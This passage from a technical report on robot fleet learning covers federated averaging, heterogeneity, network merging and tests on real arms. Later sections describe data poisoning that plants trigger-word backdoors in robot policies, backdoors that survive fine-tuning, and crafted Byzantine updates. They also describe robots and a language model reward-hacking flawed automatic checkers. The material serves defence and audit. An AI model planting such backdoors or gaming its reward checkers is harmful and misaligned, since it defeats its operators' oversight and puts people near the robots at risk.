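(C₁/α)(1 − C₀α)ᵀ + C₂ατ²/N + C₃(K − 1)α²τ + C₄α³τ²

Here α is the step size and the Cs are constants. The quantity τ accounts for the similarity between successive moments in one robot's experience, and grows only slowly as α gets smaller. The term with T in the exponent is what remains of the initial error. The term with N comes from noise in each robot's experience, most of which cancels when N independent estimates are averaged. The term with K − 1 comes from the robots' estimates drifting apart between averages, and disappears if they average after every step.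 The last term is small when α is small.

With α near log(NT)/T and K = T/N, the robots reach an error of ε after about

T ≈ 1/(Nε)

steps each, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ten robots therefore need about a tenth of the experience each, and they only have to average ten times. The fleet as a whole needs as much experience as a single robot would, so the gain is in time.

The proof assumes that every robot faces the same task in surroundings that respond in the same way, and that the robots' experiences are independent. Five delivery vehicles in one traffic jam don't have independent experiences, because they all record the same jam. The proof also covers only value estimates stored in a table or, for a fixed policy, computed by a linear formula, so it does not cover the large networks in recent robots.

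Real fleets have gained less. The four robots in the *SOP* experiment learned only 2.4 times as fast as one. *USER* (2026) reports that four arms at two sites 3 km apart all learned to insert a peg within about 2,600 seconds, roughly as long as a single arm took. Both systems trained centrally, so federated averaging did not cause the smaller gains.

### The error that more robots don't remove

Suppose two delivery vehicles have to learn one number, the distance x before a stop at which to start braking. On the dry streets where one of them works, 10 metres is best. The other works on icy streets, where 20 metres is best and a mistake costs four times as much. The total cost is

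(x − 10)² + 4(x − 20)²

which is lowest at x = 18. If the vehicles average after every small step, they get there. If each trains until it has found its own best distance before they average, they end up at 15. Adding another 100 vehicles of each kind changes neither number.

The three-metre error between 15 and 18 comes from the algorithm, and later methods can remove it. In *Achieving Tighter Finite-Time Rates for Heterogeneous Federated Stochastic Approximation under Markovian Sampling* (2025), Zhu, Heath and Mitra added a correction to each robot's local steps to counteract the pull towards that robot's own solution, and proved that the fleet then reaches the correct compromise and keeps the full N-fold speed-up. In *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), Mangold, Berthier and Moulines studied a method in which the robots improve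 the policy while they estimate its value. They showed which compromise it settles on, and that more robots still speed it up, so long as small changes in the estimates do not change the policy too sharply. For methods that adjust the policy directly, *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) still leaves this bias to future work.

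But 18 metres is itself the wrong answer for both vehicles. One brakes eight metres too early and the other two metres too late. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, showed what happens in general when robots with different surroundings average their value tables. The fleet learns the best policy for an imaginary place in which each action has the average of its real effects. A policy's value in that place can differ from its average value in the real ones by up to

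γκ₁ / (1 − γ)²

where κ₁ measures how differently the real places respond and γ, a number just below 1, sets how much the future counts. Longer training does not shrink this gap, and neither do more robots if they are as varied as the existing ones. It can get worse as tasks get longer. *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) has a similar term, Hξ, which is the number of steps in an episode multiplied by the largest mismatch between a robot's surroundings and a common model.

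The vehicles have to compromise only because x must be the same on every street. If the policy could detect ice, it could learn both distances, and the icy recordings would do no harm on dry streets. If the robots can't sense the difference, each can keep a small part of the network private. Jin and colleagues gave each robot a short private list of numbers to describe its surroundings and averaged the rest of the network across the robots. In their simulations this improved training, and a robot in a new place had to learn only the list. *On the Linear Speedup of Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning with Shared Representations* (2024) proves that N robots can each keep a private part and still learn N times as fast.

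### Exchanging networks between neighbours

Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line, and A and C can each reach only B. Each has a network with a single weight, which is 0 for A, 6 for B and 12 for C. In every round, each robot mixes in a third of each neighbour's weight:

- A(new) = 2/3 A + 1/3 B
- B(new) = 1/3 A + 1/3 B + 1/3 C
- C(new) = 1/3 B + 2/3 C

After one round their weights are 2, 6 and 10, and after two they are 3.33, 6 and 8.67. The average stays at 6, and the disagreement shrinks to 2/3 of its previous size each round. After ten rounds, about 1.7% of the original disagreement is left, since (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017, and the weights are 5.90, 6 and 6.10.

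Those ten rounds take 40 messages, which total 9.6 GB with 0.24 GB adapters. A server would produce the exact average with six messages, three in each direction, totalling 1.44 GB. But the neighbours' messages travel only short distances and may cost nothing to send over local radio.

Long lines are very slow. With the same rule, ten robots in a line need about 120 rounds to get down to 1.7%, and 96 need more than 11,000. If every robot can reach every other, one round of equal averaging is enough. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) notes that the shape of the network also affects how robust this kind of learning is.

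If the link between B and C breaks before the first round, A and B quickly agree on 3, while C stays at 12. Judging by the exchanges between A and B, the learning has converged, and nothing in them shows that a third of the fleet is missing. A link that fails in one direction can do more damage. If B still hears C but C no longer hears B, C never changes and gradually pulls the other two to 12, so its experience replaces theirs. If a link only drops out from time to time, in both directions at once, the robots still reach 6 but take longer.

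Designers therefore have to make assumptions about movement and radio range. *SyncSBC* (2026), which describes a way for a swarm to agree on what it is doing as a group, assumes that a chain of neighbours always connects any two robots. *Gaussian Processes for Modelling Spatial Fields with Robot Swarms* (2026) needs only that every robot's model eventually reaches all the others. Each robot regularly picks a random neighbour, sends that neighbour a list of the models it already has and their dates, and gets one model back. The robots keep these models separate instead of averaging them as they arrive, so a model is not diluted as it travels through the swarm.

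In this arrangement, each robot gives its network to whichever robots are in range, and no central company or server collects anything. This is harmless within one company's fleet but may not be when several operators take part. There is also no single current version of the policy, so updates are hard to test or withdraw.

### Why two good networks can average to a bad one

Two robots have learned to follow a painted line. If the line is x centimetres to the right, the robot should steer right by x, and a negative x means left. Each robot's network has two hidden units. A unit multiplies x by its input weight, sets the product to zero if it is negative, and then multiplies it by its output weight. The robot steers by the sum of the two units' outputs.

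| | Unit 1 (input, output) | Unit 2 (input, output) | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| Robot B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both robots steer perfectly, but the averaged robot goes straight ahead wherever the line is. In robot A, the first unit handles lines to the right, and in robot B, the second unit does. Swapping B's two units before averaging would not change how B steers, and the averaged robot would then steer as well as the originals.

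A large network has an enormous number of such orderings. FLEET-MERGE, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, searches for matching ones before it averages. It starts from a plain average of all the networks, then reorders one robot's units so that a blend of that network and the average imitates the robot's own recordings well. During the search it allows partial swaps, such as 70% of one unit and 30% of another, so that it can make small adjustments. It then rounds these to complete swaps, does the same for other robots, takes a new average and repeats. The recordings never leave the robots. In simulation, FLEET-MERGE combined policies for 50 tasks into one that did well on nearly all of them, and it outperformed earlier merging methods by over 50%.

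Later systems mostly avoid the problem by starting every robot from the same pretrained network, so each unit in the network starts with the same role in every robot. Duan and colleagues argue that averaging works as long as training doesn't take the robots far from that start. In their simulations, π0.5, which was pretrained on over 10,000 hours of robot data, did as well with federated training (97.5%) as with central training (97.0%). SmolVLA, pretrained on about 100 hours, reached only 75.25% with federated training against 90.0% with central training. SmolVLA is also about a seventh of the size of π0.5, so pretraining may not fully explain the difference. Two averaging rules designed for robots with differing data were more complex than plain averaging but did no better.

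RoboFL, Zhang and colleagues' system, keeps the adapters separate. The server installs each one as an "expert" and trains a router, a small network that chooses which experts to use from moment to moment. Each robot then gets back an adapter that is half its own expert and half a combination of all of them. But the server needs some recordings of its own to train the router.

### Tests on real arms

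Most of the evidence for federated robot learning comes from simulation. *FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025), the first benchmark for federated learning of manipulation, was built from more than 160,000 simulated demonstrations. *Federated Subspace Guided Vision-Language-Action Policy Distillation for Non-IID Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026) also compares its policies in simulation. *SwiftBot* (2026) mentions some earlier physical tests, in which a mixed fleet of simulated and physical robots learned to navigate and radio-controlled cars shared updates with simulated ones.

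Duan and colleagues ran the most informative test on real arms, using the SO-101, a cheap open-source arm, for six cube-stacking tasks. Each site recorded demonstrations of only its own tasks. With two sites, a centrally trained π0.5 succeeded in 70.8% of 120 trials, against 55.0% for the federated version. In a separate experiment with three sites and 180 trials, the centrally trained version succeeded in 67.8% and the federated version in 43.3%. Both gaps are larger than chance would easily explain, though the same model had shown no gap in simulation.

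The simulated robots differed only in their tasks, whereas the real sites also had different cameras, lighting, operators and calibration. Two of the sites used the same model of arm, but their recorded wrist-roll positions were about 102 degrees apart and did not overlap. The federated policy usually reached for the correct cube but then failed to grip it firmly or place it precisely, as one would expect from averaging policies trained on incompatible wrist positions.

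Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result on six tasks with a Franka arm, a more expensive research robot. RoboFL succeeded in 59.2% of trials, a centrally trained policy in 46.9%, and the two other federated methods in about 35%. But they divided the tasks among four notional robots, so the test did not include the calibration differences that Duan and colleagues found. Their central policy also used an ordinary adapter, while RoboFL had four experts and a router. A central policy could also use experts, so RoboFL's advantage may come from them rather than from where the training happened. On a small simulated benchmark of eight tasks, central training did better, 52.75% to 41.25%.

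Neither team tried learning without a server. For real arms at different sites, central training is the safer bet on this evidence.

### Sharing between different bodies

Sharing what robot arms learn is harder when they come from different makers, since even two arms of the same model can differ by 102 degrees. Their joints differ in number and length, so the command "turn joint 3 by five degrees" moves each hand to a different place. Federated averaging also requires networks of the same shape, in which each weight has the same function.

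One remedy is to record actions in terms that apply to any robot's body, such as "move the gripper two centimetres left", and let each robot calculate its own joint angles. A smaller change is to record each movement relative to the arm's current position, as the 96-robot experiment did. This removes a fixed calibration offset from the actions, but not from the policy's joint readings.

Robots can also share only part of the network. Duan and colleagues had simulated robots average the part that interprets images and instructions, while each kept its own version of the part that produces movements. The success rate of the smallest model, SmolVLA, rose from 75.25% to 85.75%, but the two larger models did not improve. Under this method, a new robot cannot download a complete policy. The server's copy lacked a trained movement part and never succeeded in tests.

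A central learner can train one network on recordings from both bodies, and the network may learn to tell the bodies apart. In one *USER* experiment, a single policy learned to press coloured buttons with two different arms. Pressing a button takes little precision, so this result is weak evidence that the same approach would work for packing a phone.

### Choosing an arrangement

A central learner is the best choice unless a company has a specific reason to use something else. It performed better than plain federated averaging across real sites, and it lets engineers watch the recordings behind a change in the policy.

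Privacy is the best reason to train at a customer's site instead of centrally. If a contract or the law keeps video inside the customer's building, the company can train there and share only adapters. It should assume that the adapters reveal something about the video. It should also compare the result with central training on a few of its own robots, because the gap between the two methods on real arms did not show up in simulation.

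Limited bandwidth is a weaker reason to train on the robots than it seems. Sending all of π0.5 both ways takes as much data as nine uncompressed phone-packaging episodes, which is 37 minutes of work. A robot that exchanges the whole network more often than that would use less data by uploading its recordings instead. An adapter takes less than a third as much data as one episode. Compressing recordings and uploading them overnight are worth trying before exchanging either the network or an adapter.

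If the robots differ, calibrating them alike and giving the policy the information it needs to tell them apart will help under any arrangement. Private parts of the network are for the differences that remain.

On an unreliable network, robots can store recordings and send them when the connection returns. Exchange between neighbours makes sense mainly when robots cannot reach a server for long periods but often meet one another, as they might in a mine. Even then, one robot should carry the results to a server whenever it can, so that somebody notices if part of the fleet has been cut off.

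The delivery company could combine pooling recordings with averaging networks. Its vehicles return to four depots, where they can upload recordings by cable. If the recordings have to stay at the depots, each depot can train one network on the recordings from its own 200 vehicles, and a server can average four networks instead of 800. The average would still include what the northern vehicles learned in the snow, so the shared policy needs some way to recognise snow before the southern vehicles use it.

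## Keeping false and hostile experience out of the pool

A shared policy can learn bad behavior from only a few vehicles, just as it can learn about snow from a few in the north. False experience gets into the pool when an operator mislabels an episode, a sensor drifts, a robot finds a shortcut that scores as success, or somebody tampers with the data.

### How one bad label reaches every robot

Suppose a robot in the phone-packaging fleet closes the box with the charging cable caught under the lid. The lid looks shut, so the operator marks the episode a success, and it goes into the pool.

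Later another robot traps the cable, and this time the operator notices. When the algorithm searches for successes that resemble this failure, the mislabeled episode probably matches better than any genuine success, because it shows the same mistake. Five such failures in a row raise the priority of the one-second chunk with the trapped cable from 0.5 to 4.20, while a chunk that matched none of them drops to 0.26. The learner then trains on the trapped-cable chunk 16 times as often as the other, and every robot receives the resulting version. If more robots then trap the cable, some of their attempts will be mislabeled as successes too.

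Each search also retrieves nine other episodes, most of them presumably genuine successes, so the policy still sees plenty of cables in the right place. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports no tests with wrong labels, so the size of the effect is unknown. An operator who marks a success as a failure does little harm, because the pool loses only one good episode and the search still mostly favours others like it.

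Labeling errors matter most when the policy is weak. Suppose operators mislabel one failure in 20 as a success. The policy that succeeded 79.2% of the time would produce 792 successes and 208 failures in 1,000 episodes, so about 10 false successes would enter the pool, or 1.3% of what the fleet copies. The earlier policy, which succeeded in 2 trials out of 120, would produce about 17 true successes and 49 false ones in the same number of episodes, so about three-quarters of what the fleet copies would be failures.

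Bad data can enter the pool even when it is labelled correctly. If a knock shifts one robot's camera, for example, objects might appear two centimetres to the left of where they are. The robot misses more often, but some attempts still succeed, and the operator rightly marks them as successes. These episodes pair shifted images with movements that work only for that robot.

### Shortcuts that score as success

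Large fleets have a strong reason to replace human judges with automatic ones. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and concludes that the cheaper and more frequent a verdict is, the less a high score reveals about the task. Human verdicts come closest to measuring what the task is meant to achieve, but they cost the most.

The simplest check of whether a task succeeded uses the robot's own joint readings. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot that judged its success this way, and varied the friction and position of the objects to provoke failures. Of the peg insertions that the robot counted as successes, 31.8% had failed. A second program caught 65% of these false successes using joint speeds, and another caught 94% using the final camera image. The 65% figure is optimistic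 because the simulator had no sensor noise.

Cameras do not solve the problem if the policy can learn to exploit errors in how their images are scored. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a network that scores an episode from camera images and the written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the drawers, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the range of chance. On a real arm, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before training.

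Robometer barely distinguished successes from wrong-drawer failures, scoring the success higher only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. It had looked more accurate because the figure for randomly chosen failures was 85%, but most of those were attempts that achieved very little. Training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, so training could replace fumbling with opening the wrong drawer, which scored far higher.

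This rule gives engineers a test to run before training. They sort the current policy's episodes by what actually happened and look for any kind of failure that scores above the outcomes it could replace. Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict which of three arrangements of cubes would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose only in that arrangement, from 20% to 69%. They fixed the problem by rescoring each episode on images that showed every object not named in the instruction back in its starting place.

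Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because a policy can learn the pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of similar problems in language models, describes a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python". Training a model with this checker cut its share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a checker made its mistake only half the time, the model did not exploit it. An operator who occasionally misses a trapped cable is therefore less dangerous than a camera that can never detect one.

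### Averaging when some robots may send anything

Fleets that use federated learning send the server updates rather than episodes, so the server has no recordings to check. Engineers can instead change how the server combines the updates to allow for Byzantine participants, which are robots that may send anything. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. A Byzantine robot may be hostile or broken, and it may behave well in some rounds.

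Suppose five delivery vehicles each propose a change to their braking distance, and four of them propose adding 8, 9, 10 and 11 centimetres. The server can combine the five proposals by taking the mean, the median (the middle value) or the trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three.

| Fifth vehicle's proposal | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
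| 12 (working normally) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 (corrupt) | 107.6 | 10 | 10 |
| −500 (corrupt) | −92.4 | 9 | 9 |

The mean tolerates no bad participants, since a single vehicle can move it by any amount. The median tolerates them as long as they are fewer than half. A trimmed mean that drops a share β (below one half) from each end tolerates a bad share of up to β. If the vehicle that proposed 11 also sends 500, the median is still 10, but the trimmed mean rises to 173. If a third vehicle sends 500, the median becomes 500.

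A policy has many weights, so the server applies the rule to each one separately, as *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) sets out. Protection costs some accuracy. For m machines with n examples each and a bad share α, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the trimmed mean an error of about

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

and the median the same plus 1/n. More machines do not reduce that extra error, although the result for the median rests on weaker assumptions.

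The larger drawback is the loss of rare lessons. Suppose the fifth vehicle is working perfectly and proposes 500 because it is the only one that has driven on ice. Both the median and the trimmed mean discard its proposal as they would a broken sensor's, because the server cannot distinguish the two using only the numbers.

### What fault-tolerant learning can guarantee

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a filter for robots that learn by trial and error. In every round, each robot tries the current policy and sends the server an update, which is its estimate of the direction in which the policy should change. The server finds the updates that lie close to more than half of all the updates, takes the one nearest to their average as a reference, and discards any update too far from that reference. A bad update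 can still get through, but only if it is fairly close to the correct one.

They proved that, with K robots, B episodes per robot per round and T rounds, the remaining error is at most

C/(T × B^(1/3)) + 8σ²/((1 − α)²KB) + 96α²σ²V/((1 − α)²B)

Here α is the share of participants that are bad, which must be below one half, σ bounds how misleading a single honest episode can be, C is a constant, and V grows slowly with K. The error is the squared slope of the policy's expected reward, which is zero when small changes to the policy no longer help. Adding robots shrinks the middle term but not the last, which comes from the bad participants.

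In simulation, a group of ten robots that included three bad ones did about as well with the filter as a group of ten good robots. The bad robots sent random numbers, acted at random or reversed their updates. Without the filter, two standard methods did worse with the mixed group than with a single good robot, and they learned nothing when the bad robots acted at random.

The cost of bad participants does not come from a weakness in this particular filter. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, studied N robots that each take T steps, and found an error of about

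1/√(λNT) + ε/√(λT)

where ε is the bad share and λ is how often the robots meet the rarest situation. They proved that no method can avoid an error of about ε/√T. The two terms are equal when ε = 1/√N, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, corruption becomes the main source of error at about 10 bad robots in a fleet of 96 or 28 in a fleet of 800. Beyond that point, collecting data for longer helps more than adding robots with the same bad share.

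Maity and Mitra also addressed the problem of honest robots whose updates differ. Some of the difference is due to chance, so their robots collect a long batch of experience before sending anything, which makes honest updates more alike. When robots visit different places, enough honest robots must have encountered each situation. To outvote one bad vehicle on braking on ice, the company needs at least three vehicles that have driven on ice, and it should compare them only with one another. If only one vehicle has driven on ice, someone should watch its recordings or send others to try the same street.

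An attacker can still beat many of these rules. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) designed updates that push the combined update in a wrong direction without looking extreme. These defeated the median, the trimmed mean and Fan and colleagues' filter. Their defence divides the robots into groups and trains a separate policy for each group. The policies then vote on every action or, for continuous movements, their outputs are combined using a form of median. The guarantee holds if the number of bad robots is less than half the number of groups. With 800 vehicles in 20 groups, it covers nine bad vehicles, but each group learns from only 40 vehicles, and every decision requires running 20 networks.

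Fleets without a server are harder to protect, since one robot that ignores its neighbours can make all their weights move towards its own. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) replaces the trusted server with a procedure that lets the honest robots agree on a result. But *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that networks with Byzantine members generally cannot learn optimal policies.

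All these guarantees assume that the share of bad robots stays below some limit, which is reasonable if robots go wrong independently. A common cause can make many robots go wrong at once and push the share past that limit. In 2025, researchers found a security flaw that could let an attack spread wirelessly from one commercial robot to another (IEEE Spectrum, *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025).

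### Poisoned episodes that pass ordinary tests

Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in the training data. An attacker can use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain word or object is present, without making the policy worse at its job.

*!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) shows that three poisoned episodes can plant a trigger word in the policy of a real robot arm. The arm's task was to move a Lego brick to a black square. One policy was trained on 320 clean episodes, a second on those plus one poisoned episode, and a third on those plus three. When the instruction contained the trigger word, the third policy moved the arm to a fixed pose and failed all 90 trials. Without the word, all three policies succeeded about half the time, so there was no obvious sign of tampering. However, each policy had only 30 trials without the word, so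 a moderate loss of skill could have gone unnoticed.

A single poisoned episode cut success with the trigger word to 6.7%, but the clean policy succeeded only 27.8% of the time with the same word, because the unfamiliar instruction disrupted it too. The experiment covered one task and one small model, and nobody knows whether three poisoned episodes would be enough in a pool of 10,000. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack in which an object in view redirects a policy's whole movement, again with about 1% of the training data poisoned.

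*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that works while the robot is running. It found that visual triggers leave a compact trace inside the network. The method locates the small patch of the image that causes the trace and masks it, which made attacks less successful with little harm to normal work. It does not address trigger words. Robust averaging offers little protection when one learner trains on all the episodes together, because the server never receives a separate update from the poisoned source.

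### Tracing, auditing and quarantining

Every episode should identify the robot that recorded it, the robot's latest calibration, the policy version the robot ran and the operator who labeled the episode. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* kept some of these records to cope with crashes. It tagged each episode with the process that controlled the robot, and each action with the policy version that produced it. If a process restarted, the system discarded any late action meant for the old process. Otherwise an action could have entered the pool paired with the wrong camera image, without any error message.

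A second person should then judge a random sample of the successes without seeing the first label. If 2% of the successes are false, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one false success. It also makes sense to watch the chunks with the highest priorities, where a wrong label does the most damage, and to compare error rates between robots and between operators. For automatic labels, a stricter threshold helps. *VLAW* (2026) accepted a success only if its checking network gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and false successes fell substantially in a sample of 40 episodes that people had also judged. A stricter threshold will probably also reject some real successes.

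Random audits are poor at finding poisoned episodes. A sample of 30 of the 323 Lego episodes would include at least one of the three poisoned ones only a quarter of the time. A simple automatic check would have caught those three because the picture never changed, but a careful attacker would avoid such an obvious sign.

Quarantine keeps new episodes out of the pool until they pass these checks. The delivery company updates its policy weekly, so a two-day delay does little harm. The 96-robot run lasted only a day, so a day's quarantine would have left its learner with nothing to train on. A fast-moving fleet could reserve long quarantines for newly repaired robots, new operators and outside data.

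### Why deleting an episode is not enough

Deleting a bad episode stops the learner from using it again but doesn't undo its effect on the policy. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, good episodes raise it by a total of 0.10, and a bad one raises it by 0.40. After the company deletes the bad episode, the weight is still 1.50. Subtracting 0.40 would not reliably repair the weight, because the learner calculated every later change from the altered weights. The robots have also been acting on the altered policy, so it affects their new episodes too.

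Say a camera on one delivery vehicle came loose on 3 March and a mechanic noticed on 24 March, after three weekly updates. The company should:

1. Go back to the last version trained before 3 March.
2. Remove that vehicle's episodes from 3 March onwards.
3. Set aside what the other vehicles recorded while running the three later versions, and readmit it after an audit.
4. Retrain from the old version on what remains.

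This works only if the company has kept its old versions and an archive of episodes. The experience pool may hold only recent successes, so it can't serve as the archive. The 96-robot system saved new episodes to permanent storage in batches of eight. In federated learning, the server needs a record of which robots contributed to each round, and the robots have to take part in the retraining.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data with less computation than retraining. *Delta-Influence* (2024) defines the ideal result as a model equivalent to one retrained from scratch without that data. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that attackers can also design data that makes unlearning slow. Neither unlearning nor retraining is reliable if the company has found only some of the poisoned data. Schoepf (2024) points out in *Potion* that any poisoned data left in the training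 set puts the backdoor into the new model.

When the source is unknown, engineers can estimate which recordings harmed the policy. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how much each demonstration contributed to a policy's success or failure in later trials, and removes the harmful ones. These estimates can be unreliable when there are few trials, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), so they are better for choosing what to inspect than what to delete.

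Restoring an old version also doesn't help if that version was already poisoned. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor planted in a general model before its users adapt it. The backdoor sits in parts of the network that further training barely changes, and it largely survived training on clean data. A company that builds its policy on such a model could restore the first version of that policy and still have the backdoor.

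## Predicting how learning robots will disturb one another

Genuine, correctly labelled episodes can still mislead a learner, because they show how well an action worked while the other robots were running an older policy. In the delivery fleet's detour example, 40 vehicles are stuck behind a broken-down lorry, and the side street has room for 12. While the policy takes the detour one time in ten, a vehicle that turns off meets about four others there and saves several minutes, and the pool correctly records a success. The learner then raises the chance of taking the detour to nine in ten, and the next time a lorry breaks down, the same vehicle meets about 35 others.

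When a robot learns alone, its surroundings may be random, but the odds stay the same. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′ is fixed, and the robot can estimate it from experience. When a second robot works in the same space, the first robot faces the odds

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) × π₂(a₂ | s)

where the sum runs over everything the second robot might do. The physics, P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), stays the same, but P₁ changes whenever the second robot's policy π₂ does. Researchers call such surroundings non-stationary. The proof that N robots can learn N times as fast assumes fixed odds, so it doesn't apply here.

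A shared policy makes the problem worse. Because human drivers change their habits at different times and in different ways, many of the changes cancel out. Vehicles that download the same new version of a policy all change at once and in the same direction.

### How every vehicle can gain while the fleet loses

Suppose a bypass always takes 30 minutes, and a shortcut takes 30 × x minutes, where x is the share of the fleet that uses it. With half the fleet on each road, the shortcut takes 15 minutes and the average trip takes 22.5. A vehicle on the bypass can save almost 15 minutes by switching, so a policy that learns from each vehicle's own trip time will send more of them to the shortcut. Each switch slows down everyone already there, but this delay doesn't show up in the record of the vehicle that switched. Because each switch still saves time for the vehicle that makes it, vehicles keep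 switching until the whole fleet is on the shortcut and every trip takes 30 minutes, a third longer than the average when the fleet was evenly split.

When vehicles choose routes selfishly, their total travel time is at most a third longer than the best possible, provided that travel times rise linearly with traffic and each vehicle is a tiny part of it. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) point out that this limit only applies to traffic that has settled, and show that vehicles learning at the same time may never settle. Their main example uses two roads where the selfish outcome would also be the best one for the group, so all the harm comes from the learning.

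### Two roads and a fleet that overshoots

Let x be the share of traffic on the first, wider road and N the total amount of traffic. The delay is 0.3 × N × x on the first road and 0.7 × N × (1 − x) on the second. The delays are equal when x = 0.7. This balanced share, b, also gives the lowest total delay.

Every vehicle picks the first road with probability x. After each round, it multiplies its probability of choosing each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's delay, and then rescales the two so that they add up to 1. Here ε is the learning rate. Dividing one new probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

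logit(x′) = logit(x) − a(x − b)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and a = N × ln(1 / (1 − ε)). For a small learning rate, a is very close to N × ε, the total traffic times the learning rate. If too many vehicles use the first road, x falls, and a sets the size of the correction.

To see when the corrections settle, suppose x differs from b by a small amount d. Near b, a change of d in x changes logit(x) by d / (b(1 − b)), so the update becomes

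d′ / (b(1 − b)) = d / (b(1 − b)) − a × d

which simplifies to

d′ = (1 − a × b(1 − b)) × d

The error shrinks only if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires

a < 2 / (b(1 − b))

For b = 0.7, the limit is about 9.5. If 60% of traffic starts on the first road, a = 5 and a = 12 give very different results.

| Updates | Share on the first road, a = 5 | Share on the first road, a = 12 |
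|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 91.5% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 44.9% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 94.3% |
| Many | 70.0% | 46.3% and 93.7% in turn |

With a = 12, the traffic ends up alternating between 46.3% and 93.7%. The average is exactly 70%, so monthly totals would look the same as if the fleet were using the roads perfectly. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the average always equals b, however large the swings. But delays are 27% higher than they would be at a steady 70%. A vehicle that always took the same road, whichever it was, would have 21% less delay than the vehicles that learn.

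A fleet can cross the limit just by growing. Suppose a fleet of 800 delivery vehicles has a = 5. If the learning rate stays the same, the fleet reaches the limit at about 1,524 vehicles, and at 1,920 vehicles, a = 12. The difference in delay between the two roads grows with the traffic, so the same learning rule makes larger corrections.

If the two roads are identical, b is 0.5 and the limit on a is 8. When a is far above this limit, almost all the traffic moves from one road to the other and back, which doubles the total delay. If the roads differ, a large enough value of a produces chaos, where the shares of traffic never settle into a repeating pattern.

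The model assumes that delay rises in direct proportion to traffic, that demand is the same in every round, and that the vehicles are so numerous that traffic behaves like a fluid. It also assumes that every vehicle has the last delay for both roads, including the one it didn't take. Chotibut and colleagues extended their results to more than two roads, delays that rise nonlinearly, vehicles that differ from one another, and finite numbers of vehicles. Perhaps the least realistic assumption for human drivers is that everybody updates at the same moment by the same rule, but a weekly release of a shared policy comes close to it. However, a neural network doesn't learn by this formula and has no single value of a that an engineer could look up. The delivery company can't use the model to calculate how many vehicles are too many, but the model does show that a learning rate that worked for a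 small fleet may be too high for a larger one.

### A hundred cars on a Nashville highway

Learned behaviour can also make shared traffic run better, and the largest test of this took place among human drivers. People who see brake lights tend to brake slightly harder than the car in front. If each car's drop in speed is 10% larger than that of the car ahead, a drop of 1 km/h grows to 6.7 km/h after 20 cars and 45 km/h after 40, and traffic comes to a stop for no visible reason. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they travel along it. Ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, does not make a line string stable on its own, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), so the line can still jam even when each car follows the next one safely.

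A single car can break up the wave by leaving a longer gap and letting it shrink when the car ahead slows down. In the example with 20 ordinary cars for every special one, the special car would have to absorb about 85% of the drop in speed to keep the wave from growing. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested the idea on a circular track with about 20 human drivers. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a wave formed and became steady after about 90 seconds, then died out soon after one car's automatic speed control came on. The wave returned when the driver took over again, which is good evidence that the automatic control had stopped it.

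In November 2022, CIRCLES, a group of universities and carmakers, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville. They put 100 cars into traffic over five days. The drivers steered while software controlled the speed.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-level design. A central server estimated the traffic ahead and sent the cars target speeds over the mobile network. It used reports sent every second by the test cars and a commercial traffic feed that averaged speeds over stretches of about half a mile and arrived some three minutes late. In each car, a controller combined the target speed with readings from the car's own sensors and overrode the standard cruise control. The software could command the Toyotas' acceleration directly, but in the Nissans and Cadillacs it could only change the cruise control's settings.

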